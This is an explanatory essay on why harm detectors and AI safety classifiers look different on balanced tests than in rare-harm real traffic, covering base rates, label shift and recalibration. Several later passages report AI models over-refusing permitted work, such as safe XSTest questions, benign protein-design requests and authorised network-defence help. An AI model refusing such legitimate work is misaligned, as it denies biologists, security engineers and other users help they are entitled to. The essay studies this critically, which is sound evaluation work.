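At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains about 10 harmful ones. The reluctant detector judges 98.98% of such a sample correctly on average. If an update made it miss every harmful conversation while still flagging 1% of harmless ones, its accuracy would fall only to 98.90%, or about eight fewer correct judgements per 10,000.

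Balanced test sets guard against this, since the broken detector's score on one would fall from 90% to 49.5%. Replacing them with natural samples and still reporting accuracy would reveal the eager detector's lean, which balanced tests can hide, because it gets 19% of natural conversations wrong. But it would also hide a detector that lets harm through.

In 1955, the psychologists Meehl and Rosen described a version of this problem in tests used to diagnose patients and predict how they would fare. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone, which a clinician can use by giving every patient the more common diagnosis. They complained that most published tests were difficult or impossible to evaluate this way, partly because base rates were "virtually never reported". A study that compares equal groups of patients also doesn't show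 whether a test meets this standard.

Their requirement is equivalent to requiring that more than half of a detector's flags be right. Compared with letting everything pass, each correct flag removes one mistake and each false alarm adds one, so flagging improves overall accuracy only if correct flags outnumber false alarms. The reluctant detector meets this condition when the base rate is above 1.2%, and the eager detector only when it is above 16%. But the requirement is too strict a rule for deciding whether to use a detector when a miss is worse than a false alarm. A smoke alarm, for example, can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false.

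Knowing the base rate helps people to some extent. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that in some experiments people used base rates, but only when the experimenter supplied them, and then even irrelevant base rates influenced their judgment. A benchmark that reports a single balanced score doesn't supply a base rate.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

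The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains perhaps the clearest example of both kinds of harm. The US Department of Energy used polygraph tests, which record heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, to screen laboratory staff for security risks. The Council calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, took a test more accurate than the research supported. The last two rows below follow from its figures.

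| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of all employees classified correctly | 84.0% | 99.5% |
| Score on a balanced set with the same error rates | 82% | 60% |

The strict threshold classifies about 99.5% of employees correctly but lets eight of the ten spies keep their access. It scores much better on overall accuracy, while a balanced test would favour the sensitive threshold. Neither score describes the choice well. Moving from the strict to the sensitive threshold catches six more spies and puts 1,559 more loyal employees under suspicion, about 260 for each extra spy caught.

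The sensitive threshold hardly leans. By the formulas of signal detection theory, both thresholds reflect the same skill, with d′ about 1.8, but the lean, c, is only about +0.1 for the sensitive threshold and about +1.75 for the strict one. The almost neutral test still fails 1,606 people, 1,598 of them wrongly. At such a low base rate, a detector needs either a strong lean towards passing or far more skill to keep false alarms down, and at this level of skill such a lean lets most of the spies pass.

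The National Research Council called the choice unacceptable and judged the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. It noted that the programmes at the Department of Energy and some other agencies produced only a small percentage of positive results. Such a programme may deter spies or prompt people to confess, but it will detect only a small proportion of the serious offenders who are not deterred and do not confess. The Council also warned that too much faith in the test could lead officials to relax other precautions. A high accuracy figure such as 99.5% makes that mistake more likely, because officials may think further checks are unnecessary.

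### How rare harm is in real use

The argument so far assumes that harm is rare in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides some of the best published evidence on AI systems. It estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or unhealthy attachment. The last three columns of the table apply the formulas above to the shares of messages.

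| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Extra false alarms per extra catch | Precision, eager | Precision, reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | about 2,000 | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 3,300 | 0.2% | 2.4% |

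(For suicide, the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

These base rates are lower than the 0.1% in the invented example. Because such messages are rare, OpenAI supplements its measurements of real traffic with tests built from difficult conversations. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates on its mental health tests do not represent average traffic.

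The base rate also depends on whether one counts users or messages. The shares of users are three to seven times as high as the shares of messages, presumably because people in distress send many ordinary messages too. A system that judges each user once a week therefore faces a less lopsided base rate than one that judges every message. It may still produce more false alarms per person if it flags a user whenever any single message looks worrying. With a false alarm rate of 1% per message and 50 messages a week, it would flag about 40% of harmless users, assuming the mistakes are independent.

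According to City AM's *ChatGPT*, a newspaper report on OpenAI's announcement, the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania came to roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million users. If the eager detector judged each user once, it would miss 5,600 of those 560,000 people and wrongly flag about 152 million others. The reluctant detector would miss about 106,000 and wrongly flag 8 million. The harm from wrong flags depends heavily on what a flag leads to, since an unneeded link to a helpline does less harm than a suspended account.

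OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations, and it uses the same example as Axelsson, a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It also warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when the thing measured is so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 could produce the whole 0.01% figure for psychosis and mania. The true rates could therefore be well below the published ones, which would make the base rates even more lopsided. They could also be higher if OpenAI's system misses many cases.

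These figures concern distress and attachment, so they do not show how common fraud, harassment or requests for help with weapons are. The estimates for unsafe content and malicious requests mentioned earlier were much higher, at 7.2% in the Taiwanese training data and roughly 8% in *PreAct-Bench*. At 8%, each extra catch comes with about 12 false alarms instead of thousands, and 88% of the reluctant detector's flags would be right, compared with 31% of the eager detector's. Harm is in the minority in all these estimates, but its share varies by a factor of several hundred, so an operator who knows only that harm is "rare" cannot predict whether most flags will be right.

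### Where harm is not rare

Some systems process only cases that an earlier step has selected. A moderation team may, for example, review only messages that users have reported. Suppose 1% of all messages are harmful, and users report 30% of the harmful ones and 0.3% of the harmless ones. About half of the reported messages are then harmful, so a classifier's balanced accuracy is close to the share of reports it will classify correctly, provided the test messages resemble the reported ones.

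A first classifier can have the same effect as user reports. At a base rate of 1%, 45% of the messages the reluctant detector flags are harmful, so a second system that checks those flags gets a nearly balanced mix. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 7.5% of the flagged messages are harmful, so the second system still gets mostly harmless ones. Messages in either queue are also likely to be harder to judge than average, since the harmless ones looked harmful enough to be reported or flagged.

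Medical screening often works in two stages for this reason. The National Research Council observed that doctors only occasionally screen for very rare conditions, and that when they do, they have either a far more accurate test than the polygraph or a better follow-up test for those who test positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up test, so the Council advised that if agencies used it at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation.

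When most cases in a queue are harmful, a lean towards flagging adds less than one false alarm for each extra harmful case caught. If 90% of the cases are harmful, it adds only one false alarm for every nine extra catches, and a lean towards passing leads to more errors on the common class. The eager detector would then be wrong on 2.8% of cases and the reluctant one on 17.2%, the reverse of their positions at a base rate of 10%.

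Moderators can learn little from a well-filled queue about the harm outside it. In the example with user reports, 70% of harmful messages never reach them. Even with a perfect classifier to sort the reports, the service would miss most of the harm, because the users who decide what to report lean strongly towards letting things pass.

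## Whether error rates measured on the test carry over to real use

The calculations in the previous section applied a detector's two error rates from a test to real traffic. That works only if the harmful messages in the traffic resemble the harmful ones in the test, and likewise for the harmless messages.

### Label shift, covariate shift and changed definitions

Let x be a case, such as a message or an X-ray, and y its true kind. Let p stand for probabilities in the test and q for probabilities in use. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define label shift as a change in the mix of the two kinds while the cases within each kind stay alike:

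q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y)

One example is a system that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. During an outbreak, more patients have pneumonia, but the disease leaves the same signs on an X-ray as before, and healthy lungs look the same too.

Covariate shift is a change in which cases turn up, while the chance that a given case is positive stays the same:

q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x)

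Suppose the clinic starts to treat many heavy smokers, whose X-rays show more shadows of all kinds. Patients with a given kind of X-ray have pneumonia as often as before, but ambiguous X-rays are now more common. The false alarm rate may rise because a larger share of the patients without pneumonia have X-rays that look like it.

A tester generally can't assume both label shift and covariate shift. Suppose that 90% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do. If the share of patients who have pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5% and those cough rates stay the same, as label shift assumes, the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia rises from about 1% to 32%. Under covariate shift, that chance would have stayed at about 1%.

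The definition of a positive case can also change while the cases stay the same. The annotators of DKHate, a collection of Danish social media comments, labelled any comment containing profanity as offensive. A platform that bans only hate speech would count many of those comments as harmless. A detector that flags swearing would be correct under DKHate's labels but would raise false alarms on that platform.

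### Why label shift leaves the error rates alone

Under label shift, the test's error rates hold in use. The detection rate is the sum, over all possible cases, of how common each case is among harmful ones, counting only the cases the detector flags:

detection rate = Σ p(x | harmful) × [1 if the detector flags x, otherwise 0]

Label shift leaves p(x | harmful) unchanged, and a fixed detector treats the same case the same way, so every term in the sum is unchanged. The same argument applies to the false alarm rate, with harmless cases in place of harmful ones. Lipton and colleagues prove this for any fixed classifier, even a biased or inaccurate one. An operator can therefore put the test's error rates and the new base rate into the formula for precision. (The formulas that correct a detector's scores for a new base rate rely on the same assumption.)

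Results for a recent guard model show that error rates measured on a test can carry over well or fail badly. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained a guard on WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, and tested it on several datasets. The harmful shares below for the first three datasets are calculated from the rates they report.

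| Test set | Harmful share | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 86.6% | 6.1% | 91.7% |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 90.6% | 5.3% | 56.6% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 54% | 94.1% | 40.1% | 73.3% |
| XSTest | 44% | 95.5% | 4.0% | 95.0% |

ToxicChat consists of real conversations between users and an AI. If the error rates from WildGuardMix had carried over exactly, precision on ToxicChat would have been 52%. It was actually 57%. The lower share of harmful examples therefore accounts for the whole fall from 92%, and slightly better error rates offset a little of it. An operator could have predicted the precision on ToxicChat quite well from the WildGuardMix results alone.

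The same calculation would have predicted a precision of 94% on AEGIS2.0, far above the actual 73%. The guard wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless prompts there, more than six times its rate on WildGuardMix, and an operator could not have foreseen this from the WildGuardMix results. Part of the reason may be a different definition of harm. When Islam and colleagues trained a version of the guard on AEGIS2.0's own labels, it wrongly flagged only 16% of the same prompts and still detected 90% of the harmful ones.

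### How far F1 falls when only the mix changes

A drop in F1 on realistic data can look like proof that a detector's error rates have worsened, but F1 can fall a long way without any such change. With π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate,

F1 = 2πd / [π(1 + d) + (1 − π)f]

As π falls, the false alarms in the last term grow relative to everything else. In the extreme case, a detector flags everything, so d and f are both 1 at any base rate. Its F1 is 0.67 on a balanced set and 0.23 at a base rate of 13%.

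Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, found such a detector when they tested systems on the DKHate comments. One small model, ScandiBERT, scored 0.66 on the balanced test by calling every comment offensive. They also fine-tuned four larger language models and tried each with eleven prompts. The best F1 was 0.84 on a balanced test set and 0.62 at the corpus's natural mix, in which 13% of comments are offensive. They conclude that relying on balanced tests alone risks overstating how ready a detector is for use.

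The two scores come from versions of Gemma-2-9B with different training and prompts, so they do not show one system getting worse. The published precision and detection rates are enough to calculate what each version would have scored at the other mix if its error rates had stayed the same.

| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Detection rate | False alarm rate | F1 at 50% | F1 at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
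| Best on the balanced set | 86% | 19% | 0.84 | 0.55 (calculated) |
| Best at the natural mix | 67% | 8% | 0.77 (calculated) | 0.62 |

The formula alone gives a drop of 0.29 for the balanced winner, more than the reported 0.22. The reported drop is smaller because a version that flags comments less readily scored highest at the natural mix. A developer who chose by the balanced score would have picked the version that flags more readily, which this calculation ranks lower at the natural rate of 13%. These figures are rough because the balanced test had only 85 comments, about 43 of them harmless, which gives the false alarm rate of 19% a standard error of 6 points. Each result also comes from a single run, and each winner is the best of 44 combinations of model and prompt, which inflates both winning scores.

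One comparison in the study comes closer to testing the same system twice. Gemma, fine-tuned on balanced data and given the plain yes-or-no prompt that scored best on the balanced set, scored only 0.28 at the natural mix. It still detected 86% of harmful comments, but its precision of 16% implies that it flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones, compared with a fifth on the balanced set. The researchers may have fine-tuned the model separately for each setting and got quite different detectors. That is more likely than a difference in the comments, because both test sets came from the same corpus. Label shift preserves the error rates of a fixed detector, but retraining with the same recipe may produce a different one.

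Even 13% is probably too high for an ordinary platform. Adl Zarabi and colleagues cite an estimate that 2–3% of posts on Twitter on a representative day were hateful. They attribute the higher share in DKHate to its broad definition of offensive language and to its makers finding some comments by searching for offensive words. At 2.5%, the two versions in the table would score 0.19 and 0.29, but this calculation assumes the same error rates, which a narrower definition would change.

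Earlier work in computer security found causes of inflated scores besides the mix. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Pendlebury and colleagues examined Android malware detectors with published F1 scores of up to 0.99. They argued that many test sets held an unrealistic share of malware, and that many detectors had been trained on apps newer than some of those in the test. A base-rate formula can correct for the wrong share of malware but not for training on newer apps, because new malware differs from old and the detection rate itself falls when a detector hasn't been trained on similar malware.

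A language model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 of 68% on BigVul, an older dataset for finding security flaws in program code, but 3% on PrimeVul (2024), which Ding and colleagues built for the same task. The drop in the share of flawed functions, from roughly 6% in BigVul to 3% in PrimeVul, explains little of this fall. If the model's precision and detection rate on BigVul were about equal, halving that share would have lowered its F1 only to about 60%. Most of the fall must therefore come from PrimeVul's other changes: more accurate labels, the removal of code that appeared in both the training and the test data, and a split by date.

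### Harmless test items are often unusually hard

Safety test designers often break the label shift assumption on purpose. They include hard benign cases, which are chosen or written to resemble harmful ones, because ordinary requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets would reveal little about where a system's boundary between harmless and harmful lies.

The standard example is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite with 250 safe questions of ten types, each of which looks unsafe in a different way. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some are about violence in a video game, and some ask for private facts about fictional characters. For contrast, the suite has 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing the safe ones, such as changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person.

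In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that mentioned violence or crime in a safe setting such as a game. Llama 2 without the system prompt fully refused 14%, and GPT-4 fully refused 6%. Röttger and colleagues say that models refuse such questions because they are too sensitive to certain words. Their results do not show how often Llama 2 refused ordinary requests, most of which contain no such words.

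An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 1% of harmless traffic is hard and the detector wrongly flags 10% of it, while it flags only 0.05% of the rest. Its overall false alarm rate is

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.05% ≈ 0.15%

A test containing only hard benign cases would give a false alarm rate of 10%, about 67 times the real rate. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the detector catches 90% of those, its precision would be 0.9% at the test's false alarm rate but 38% at the real one. An operator who relied on the test might reject a usable detector.

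The correction requires knowing what share of real traffic is hard, which test results don't include. If that share were 5% instead of 1%, the overall false alarm rate would be 0.55%, and precision would fall to 14%.

A test may also be easier than its makers intended. The guard in the table above flagged a smaller share of the harmless questions in XSTest than in WildGuardMix or ToxicChat. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers have had years to train their systems on questions like these. A low false alarm rate on XSTest may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on other kinds of hard cases.

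### Harmful test items are often unusually blatant

The detection rate, by contrast, can make a model look better on the test than it would in real use. Röttger and colleagues made their 200 unsafe questions clearly unsafe to expose models that answer everything, and GPT-4 refused all but one. They caution that these questions are not a comprehensive test of safety, and a person who wants help with a crime has reason to ask less openly.

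A study of biology requests shows how much explicit wording can matter. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 language models 15 requests that openly sought to make something more harmful, with no mention of defence, diagnosis or treatment. They also gave the models 47 "dual-use" requests, which concerned dangerous toxins or pathogens but described a legitimate research purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of the open requests and 17% of the dual-use ones. Many dual-use requests may deserve an answer, so 17% is not a detection rate. But someone with bad intentions could describe a research purpose too, and the 96% offers little assurance about that case. (The pattern is not universal. GPT-5.4 Mini refused more of the dual-use requests than of the open ones.)

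Detection rates also vary between datasets that were not designed to contain blatant examples. When Islam and colleagues trained their guard on ToxicChat, it detected 85% of the harmful prompts in that dataset but only 63% of those in WildGuardMix. The detection rate of the service Tuzhykov tested fell by a similar amount when a different language model wrote the harmful messages.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of blatant requests and 50% of disguised ones, and half of the harmful requests in real traffic are disguised. It then misses 27.5% of harmful requests, but a test with only blatant ones would put the miss rate at 5%. If that test also included the hard benign cases from the earlier example, it would greatly overstate false alarms and understate misses. It would make a lean towards flagging look more damaging than it is on average, and a lean towards passing look safer.

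### The people who bear the false alarms

In the example of hard benign cases, the low average false-alarm rate hides how unevenly the errors fall. In a million harmless messages, the 10,000 hard ones produce 1,000 false alarms and the other 990,000 produce 495, so two thirds of the false alarms come from 1% of the traffic. Hard messages come disproportionately from people whose harmless work resembles misuse, such as biologists and security engineers, so these people meet more refusals than they would if hard messages were spread evenly among users.

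If errors are independent, someone who sends 20 hard messages has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 1% for someone who sends 20 ordinary messages. If an update doubled the false alarm rate on hard messages to 20%, the overall rate would rise only from 0.15% to 0.25%. The operator might barely notice, but a biologist who sends only hard messages would have one in five refused.

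Published averages have the same limitation. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified interventions as well as false alarms. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the safeguards pass certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. The average can therefore hide large differences between users, since a virologist may trigger the safeguards every day and a novelist may never do so.

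Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence measured how often models refuse benign requests that biologists might make. They paired each of 47 dual-use requests with a benign one that set the same protein-design task for a human protein with no known security concern. The 19 models refused 20% of the benign requests overall. Thirteen models refused 6% or fewer, while GPT-5.5 refused 58%, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% and Kimi K2.6 refused 92%.

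These high rates do not all have the same cause. Kimi K2.6 barely distinguished between dual-use and benign requests, refusing 95% of the dual-use ones and almost as many of the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished between them much better, refusing all of the dual-use requests and 33% of the benign ones. Opus 4.7 also refused all of the dual-use requests, but it refused more than twice as many benign ones as Opus 4.5. Since Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use request, stricter behaviour could only add refusals of benign ones. This looks like a stronger lean, although the tests went through the companies' online services, so it is unclear whether the model or a separate filter made the decision.

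The refusal rate for benign requests also varied by task. The four Anthropic models in the study refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure, 84% of those to design an enzyme, and all of those to make a protein more stable. How often a user's benign requests are refused would therefore depend on their speciality within biology as well as their profession.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports similar trouble. It describes an earlier Claude Opus model refusing to explain what a k-mer is (a short stretch of a DNA sequence) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September 2026, Opus 5.5 refused to research how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in patient samples, while Opus 5 and several openly available models answered the question. This is one person's account, but it shows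 that refusals don't always match how dangerous a topic is.

For security engineers, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real work. It analysed 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending computer networks in a US competition. The event was authorised and the students were defending their own systems, so the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake. They counted vague answers as refusals. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help closing a system's weak points and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading system logs.

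The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused students who explained that they had permission more often than those who did not. When Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations from those requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to treat such statements as suspicious because attackers make them too. If so, the models refused some defenders partly for trying to show that their work was harmless.

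## Correcting scores for a new base rate

If a detector gives each message a probability of harm rather than just a verdict, an operator can adjust those probabilities to a new base rate without retraining the detector. The adjustment takes one multiplication per message. It depends on label shift and on the probabilities having been accurate for the developer's test population.

### Calibration holds for one population

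A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the messages with a score of 0.8 are harmful. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write the condition as

P(harmful | score = s) = s

The left-hand side depends on which messages one counts, so *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) defines calibration only with respect to a given population.

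Suppose a balanced test has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, and that 95 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones score 0.95. That score is calibrated, because 95 of those 100 messages are harmful. If the detector then runs on traffic with the same 1,000 harmful messages and 999,000 harmless ones of the same sort, about 5,000 harmless messages will score 0.95, and only 1.9% of the messages with that score will be harmful. The same detector is no longer calibrated on this traffic.

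According to Flores and colleagues, developers often deliberately train medical risk scores on a more balanced mix of patients than doctors will see.

Calibration is also no guarantee of skill. A detector that gives every message the base rate as its score is perfectly calibrated and useless. Sun and colleagues separate the two properties by splitting a detector's mean squared error into parts:

mean squared error = variance of the labels − sharpness + miscalibration

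Sharpness measures how much the true rate of harm differs between high and low scores. The constant detector has no sharpness, but its mean squared error is only 0.001 at a base rate of 0.1%, because the labels hardly vary. When harm is rare, a low mean squared error can therefore be as uninformative as high accuracy.

### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a message x is harmful:

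odds of harm = [π / (1 − π)] × [p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)]

Under label shift the second factor stays the same when the base rate π changes. Let π₀ be the base rate for which the score was calibrated and π₁ the new one. Dividing the new version of the equation by the old one removes the second factor, which nobody needs to know:

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

For a detector calibrated on balanced data, the old prior odds are 1. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the new prior odds are 1/999, so the correction divides the odds of every score by 999.

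| Score on balanced data | Odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.019 | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.099 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 10 | 91% |

The correction keeps all messages in the same order, so it doesn't make the classifier better at telling the two classes apart. Correcting the scores and flagging everything above 0.5 selects the same messages as leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.999.

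Correcting the threshold for the base rate greatly reduces false alarms but misses more harmful conversations. Suppose the classifier with d′ = 3 screens a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. With its threshold midway, it catches 933 of them and wrongly flags about 66,700 others. In the bell-curve model, the correction raises the threshold by ln(999)/d′, or 2.3 standard deviations. The classifier then raises only about 70 false alarms, and three quarters of its flags are right, but it catches just 211 harmful conversations. It makes about 860 mistakes in total, against 1,000 for a system that flags nothing. The corrected threshold minimizes this classifier's total mistakes, but an operator who thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm would want a lower one.

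Flores and colleagues point out that a score needs to be calibrated only around the probabilities at which a decision changes. When harm is this rare, those are the scores near 0.999. If 99% of the messages with a score of 0.999 are harmful in balanced data, the score is off by less than one percentage point. But after correction for the real base rate, the probability of harm is 9%, not 50%. A tester would need hundreds of messages with that score to notice the difference. Among 500 of them, about 5 would be harmless instead of the expected 0 or 1.

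Some systems don't report scores finely enough for this correction. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a set of options the customer supplies, rounds them to two decimals. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) also reports that Jev gave the right answer a probability of exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the dataset. The correction works by multiplication, so it can't raise a zero. A rounded score of 1.00 can stand for anything from 0.995 upwards, so at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 the corrected probability could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

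### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled traffic

An operator usually doesn't know the new base rate, but can estimate it from the detector's output on real traffic without labelling any of it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) proposed a method based on expectation-maximisation, a general technique for alternating between guessing hidden facts and updating an estimate. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, set out its steps:

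1. Take the old base rate as the initial guess.
2. Correct every score in the traffic with the formula above, using the current guess as the new base rate.
3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The procedure works because the average probability of harm should equal the share of messages that are harmful, so if the two differ, the guessed base rate is wrong.

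In an invented example, a detector calibrated on balanced data gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1. Of 1,000 new messages, 180 score 0.9 and 820 score 0.1. The average score is 24.4%, which replaces 50% as the estimate of the base rate. Correcting the scores for this new estimate turns 0.9 into 74% and 0.1 into 3.5%, and the average across all messages falls to 16.2%. The next rounds give 13.2%, 11.7% and 11.0%, and the estimate settles at 10%. At that base rate, an original score of 0.9 means a 50% chance of harm. About 90 of the 180 high-scoring messages and 10 of the 820 low-scoring ones are then harmful, a total of 100 in 1,000, which matches the 10% estimate.

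Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood, the quantity this procedure maximises, has no lower peaks at which it could get stuck.

Black Box Shift Estimation, the method of Lipton and colleagues, needs only the detector's verdicts. The share r of the traffic that the detector flags is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms, like the rate that a judge reports in the formula given earlier. Solving that formula for the base rate gives

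π = (r − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

An operator measures the two error rates on labelled cases, measures the share of traffic that the detector flags, and puts the three numbers into the formula. If the detector in the example flags every message that scores 0.9, its detection rate on balanced data is 90% and its false alarm rate is 10%. It flags 18% of the new messages, so the estimated base rate is (18 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 10%.

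Lipton and colleagues write the same calculation with a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true kind receives each verdict, so that it works for any number of kinds. With two kinds and a balanced labelled set, it comes to two equations:

0.45 × w₁ + 0.05 × w₀ = 0.18

0.05 × w₁ + 0.45 × w₀ = 0.82

The numbers on the left are shares of the labelled set. For example, 45% of it consists of harmful messages that the detector flags. The numbers on the right are the shares of the traffic that the detector flags and that it lets pass. Inverting the matrix gives w₁ = 0.2 and w₀ = 1.8. Harmful messages are therefore a fifth as common in the traffic as in the labelled set, so they make up 10% of the traffic, compared with 50% of the labelled set.

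The two methods give the same result here because the detector has only two scores. With finer scores, expectation-maximisation uses more information, but it relies on calibrated scores. Black Box Shift Estimation works even for a biased or badly calibrated detector, as long as the detector's error rates stay the same.

The method also gives a good reason to balance a labelled set. Lipton and colleagues recommend equal numbers of each kind when a developer cannot foresee the mix in use, because the developer can then always correct the scores later. A developer who already expects harm to be rare should add more harmless cases, since the false alarm rate will matter most.

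### Calibrating before estimating

Alexandari and colleagues compared the two approaches on image datasets with simulated label shift. With the raw scores of neural networks, which are often poorly calibrated, expectation-maximisation usually did worse than Black Box Shift Estimation. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant T, helped it a great deal on some datasets and only a little on others. The researchers usually got better results with bias-corrected temperature scaling, which also adds a constant for each class. With two classes it amounts to

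repaired log-odds = (old log-odds / T) + b

The constant b can remove a lean from the scores. Dividing by T never moves a score across 0.5, so temperature scaling changed none of the decisions in Hu's study of moderators.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, with the most severe shift and 8,000 images. The figures are median squared errors in the estimated ratios of new to old class shares, so lower is better. The version of Black Box Shift Estimation shown here averages predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted classes.

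| Repair to the scores | Expectation-maximisation | Black Box Shift Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.00022 | 0.00104 |

The researchers raised the share of healthy cases from 73% to 90% in a set of eye photographs used to detect damage from diabetes. Expectation-maximisation improved the classifier's accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points with raw scores and 3.7 points after bias-corrected calibration. "Hard to beat" seems a fair description of the combination, although a refined version of Black Box Shift Estimation was slightly better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, when the shift was mild and the sample large.

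Alexandari and colleagues also used the detector's average score on its labelled set as the old base rate in the formula. If that average is 55% although half the cases are harmful, the formula should use 55%. Otherwise the procedure will estimate a shift even when the traffic has the same mix as the labelled set.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes a method designed to rely less on calibration. It starts with the cases the classifier is most confident about and counts their labels. It then goes through the remaining cases in order of confidence, correcting each one and updating the count. The paper reports smaller errors than with expectation-maximisation on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. The method may work less well for rare harm, because it counts a case as harmful only if harm is more likely than not. In the earlier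 example with d′ = 3, fewer than 300 conversations in a million meet that condition even with the right base rate, although 1,000 are harmful.

The correction needs an old base rate, and a language model that nobody trained for the task has none. Iqbal and colleagues substituted Jev's average prediction on a set of unlabelled examples. Under simulated shift, expectation-maximisation with this substitute reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech. It made no clear difference on three other datasets. For such a model, poor calibration is a bigger problem than the base rate. Jev's calibration error on hate speech was 28 points before any shift, and recalibrating with labelled examples helped far more than expectation-maximisation did.

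An operator who can label some of the new traffic should still begin with the old data. Sun and colleagues analysed an approach that first calibrates the detector on plentiful old data, then uses the new labels only to adjust for the new base rate. In their analysis, reducing the error to a hundredth multiplies the number of new labels needed by about 100 with this approach and by about 1,000 with recalibration from scratch.

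### Where the estimates fail

These methods are least reliable when harm is very rare, which is when an operator needs them most. Suppose a developer measures the reluctant detector's false alarm rate as 1% on 100 harmless messages. That measurement has a standard error of one percentage point, which gives the estimated base rate a standard error of about 1.2 points. A true base rate of 1% is then indistinguishable from zero. If the detector flags only 0.9% of the traffic, the estimate is negative. Lipton and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero. To estimate a base rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 points, the developer would need nearly 400,000 labelled harmless messages.

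The estimate is also unreliable if the detector can barely tell the two kinds apart. The formula divides by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, known as Youden's index, and when this gap is close to zero, the confusion matrix is nearly singular. For Llama-3.1-8B in Hu's study, the gap was only 7.5 points, so an error of one point in the share of flagged traffic would move the estimated base rate by 13 points. Lipton and colleagues make no correction in such cases. Balanced accuracy depends only on this gap, so it indicates how well the estimate will work.

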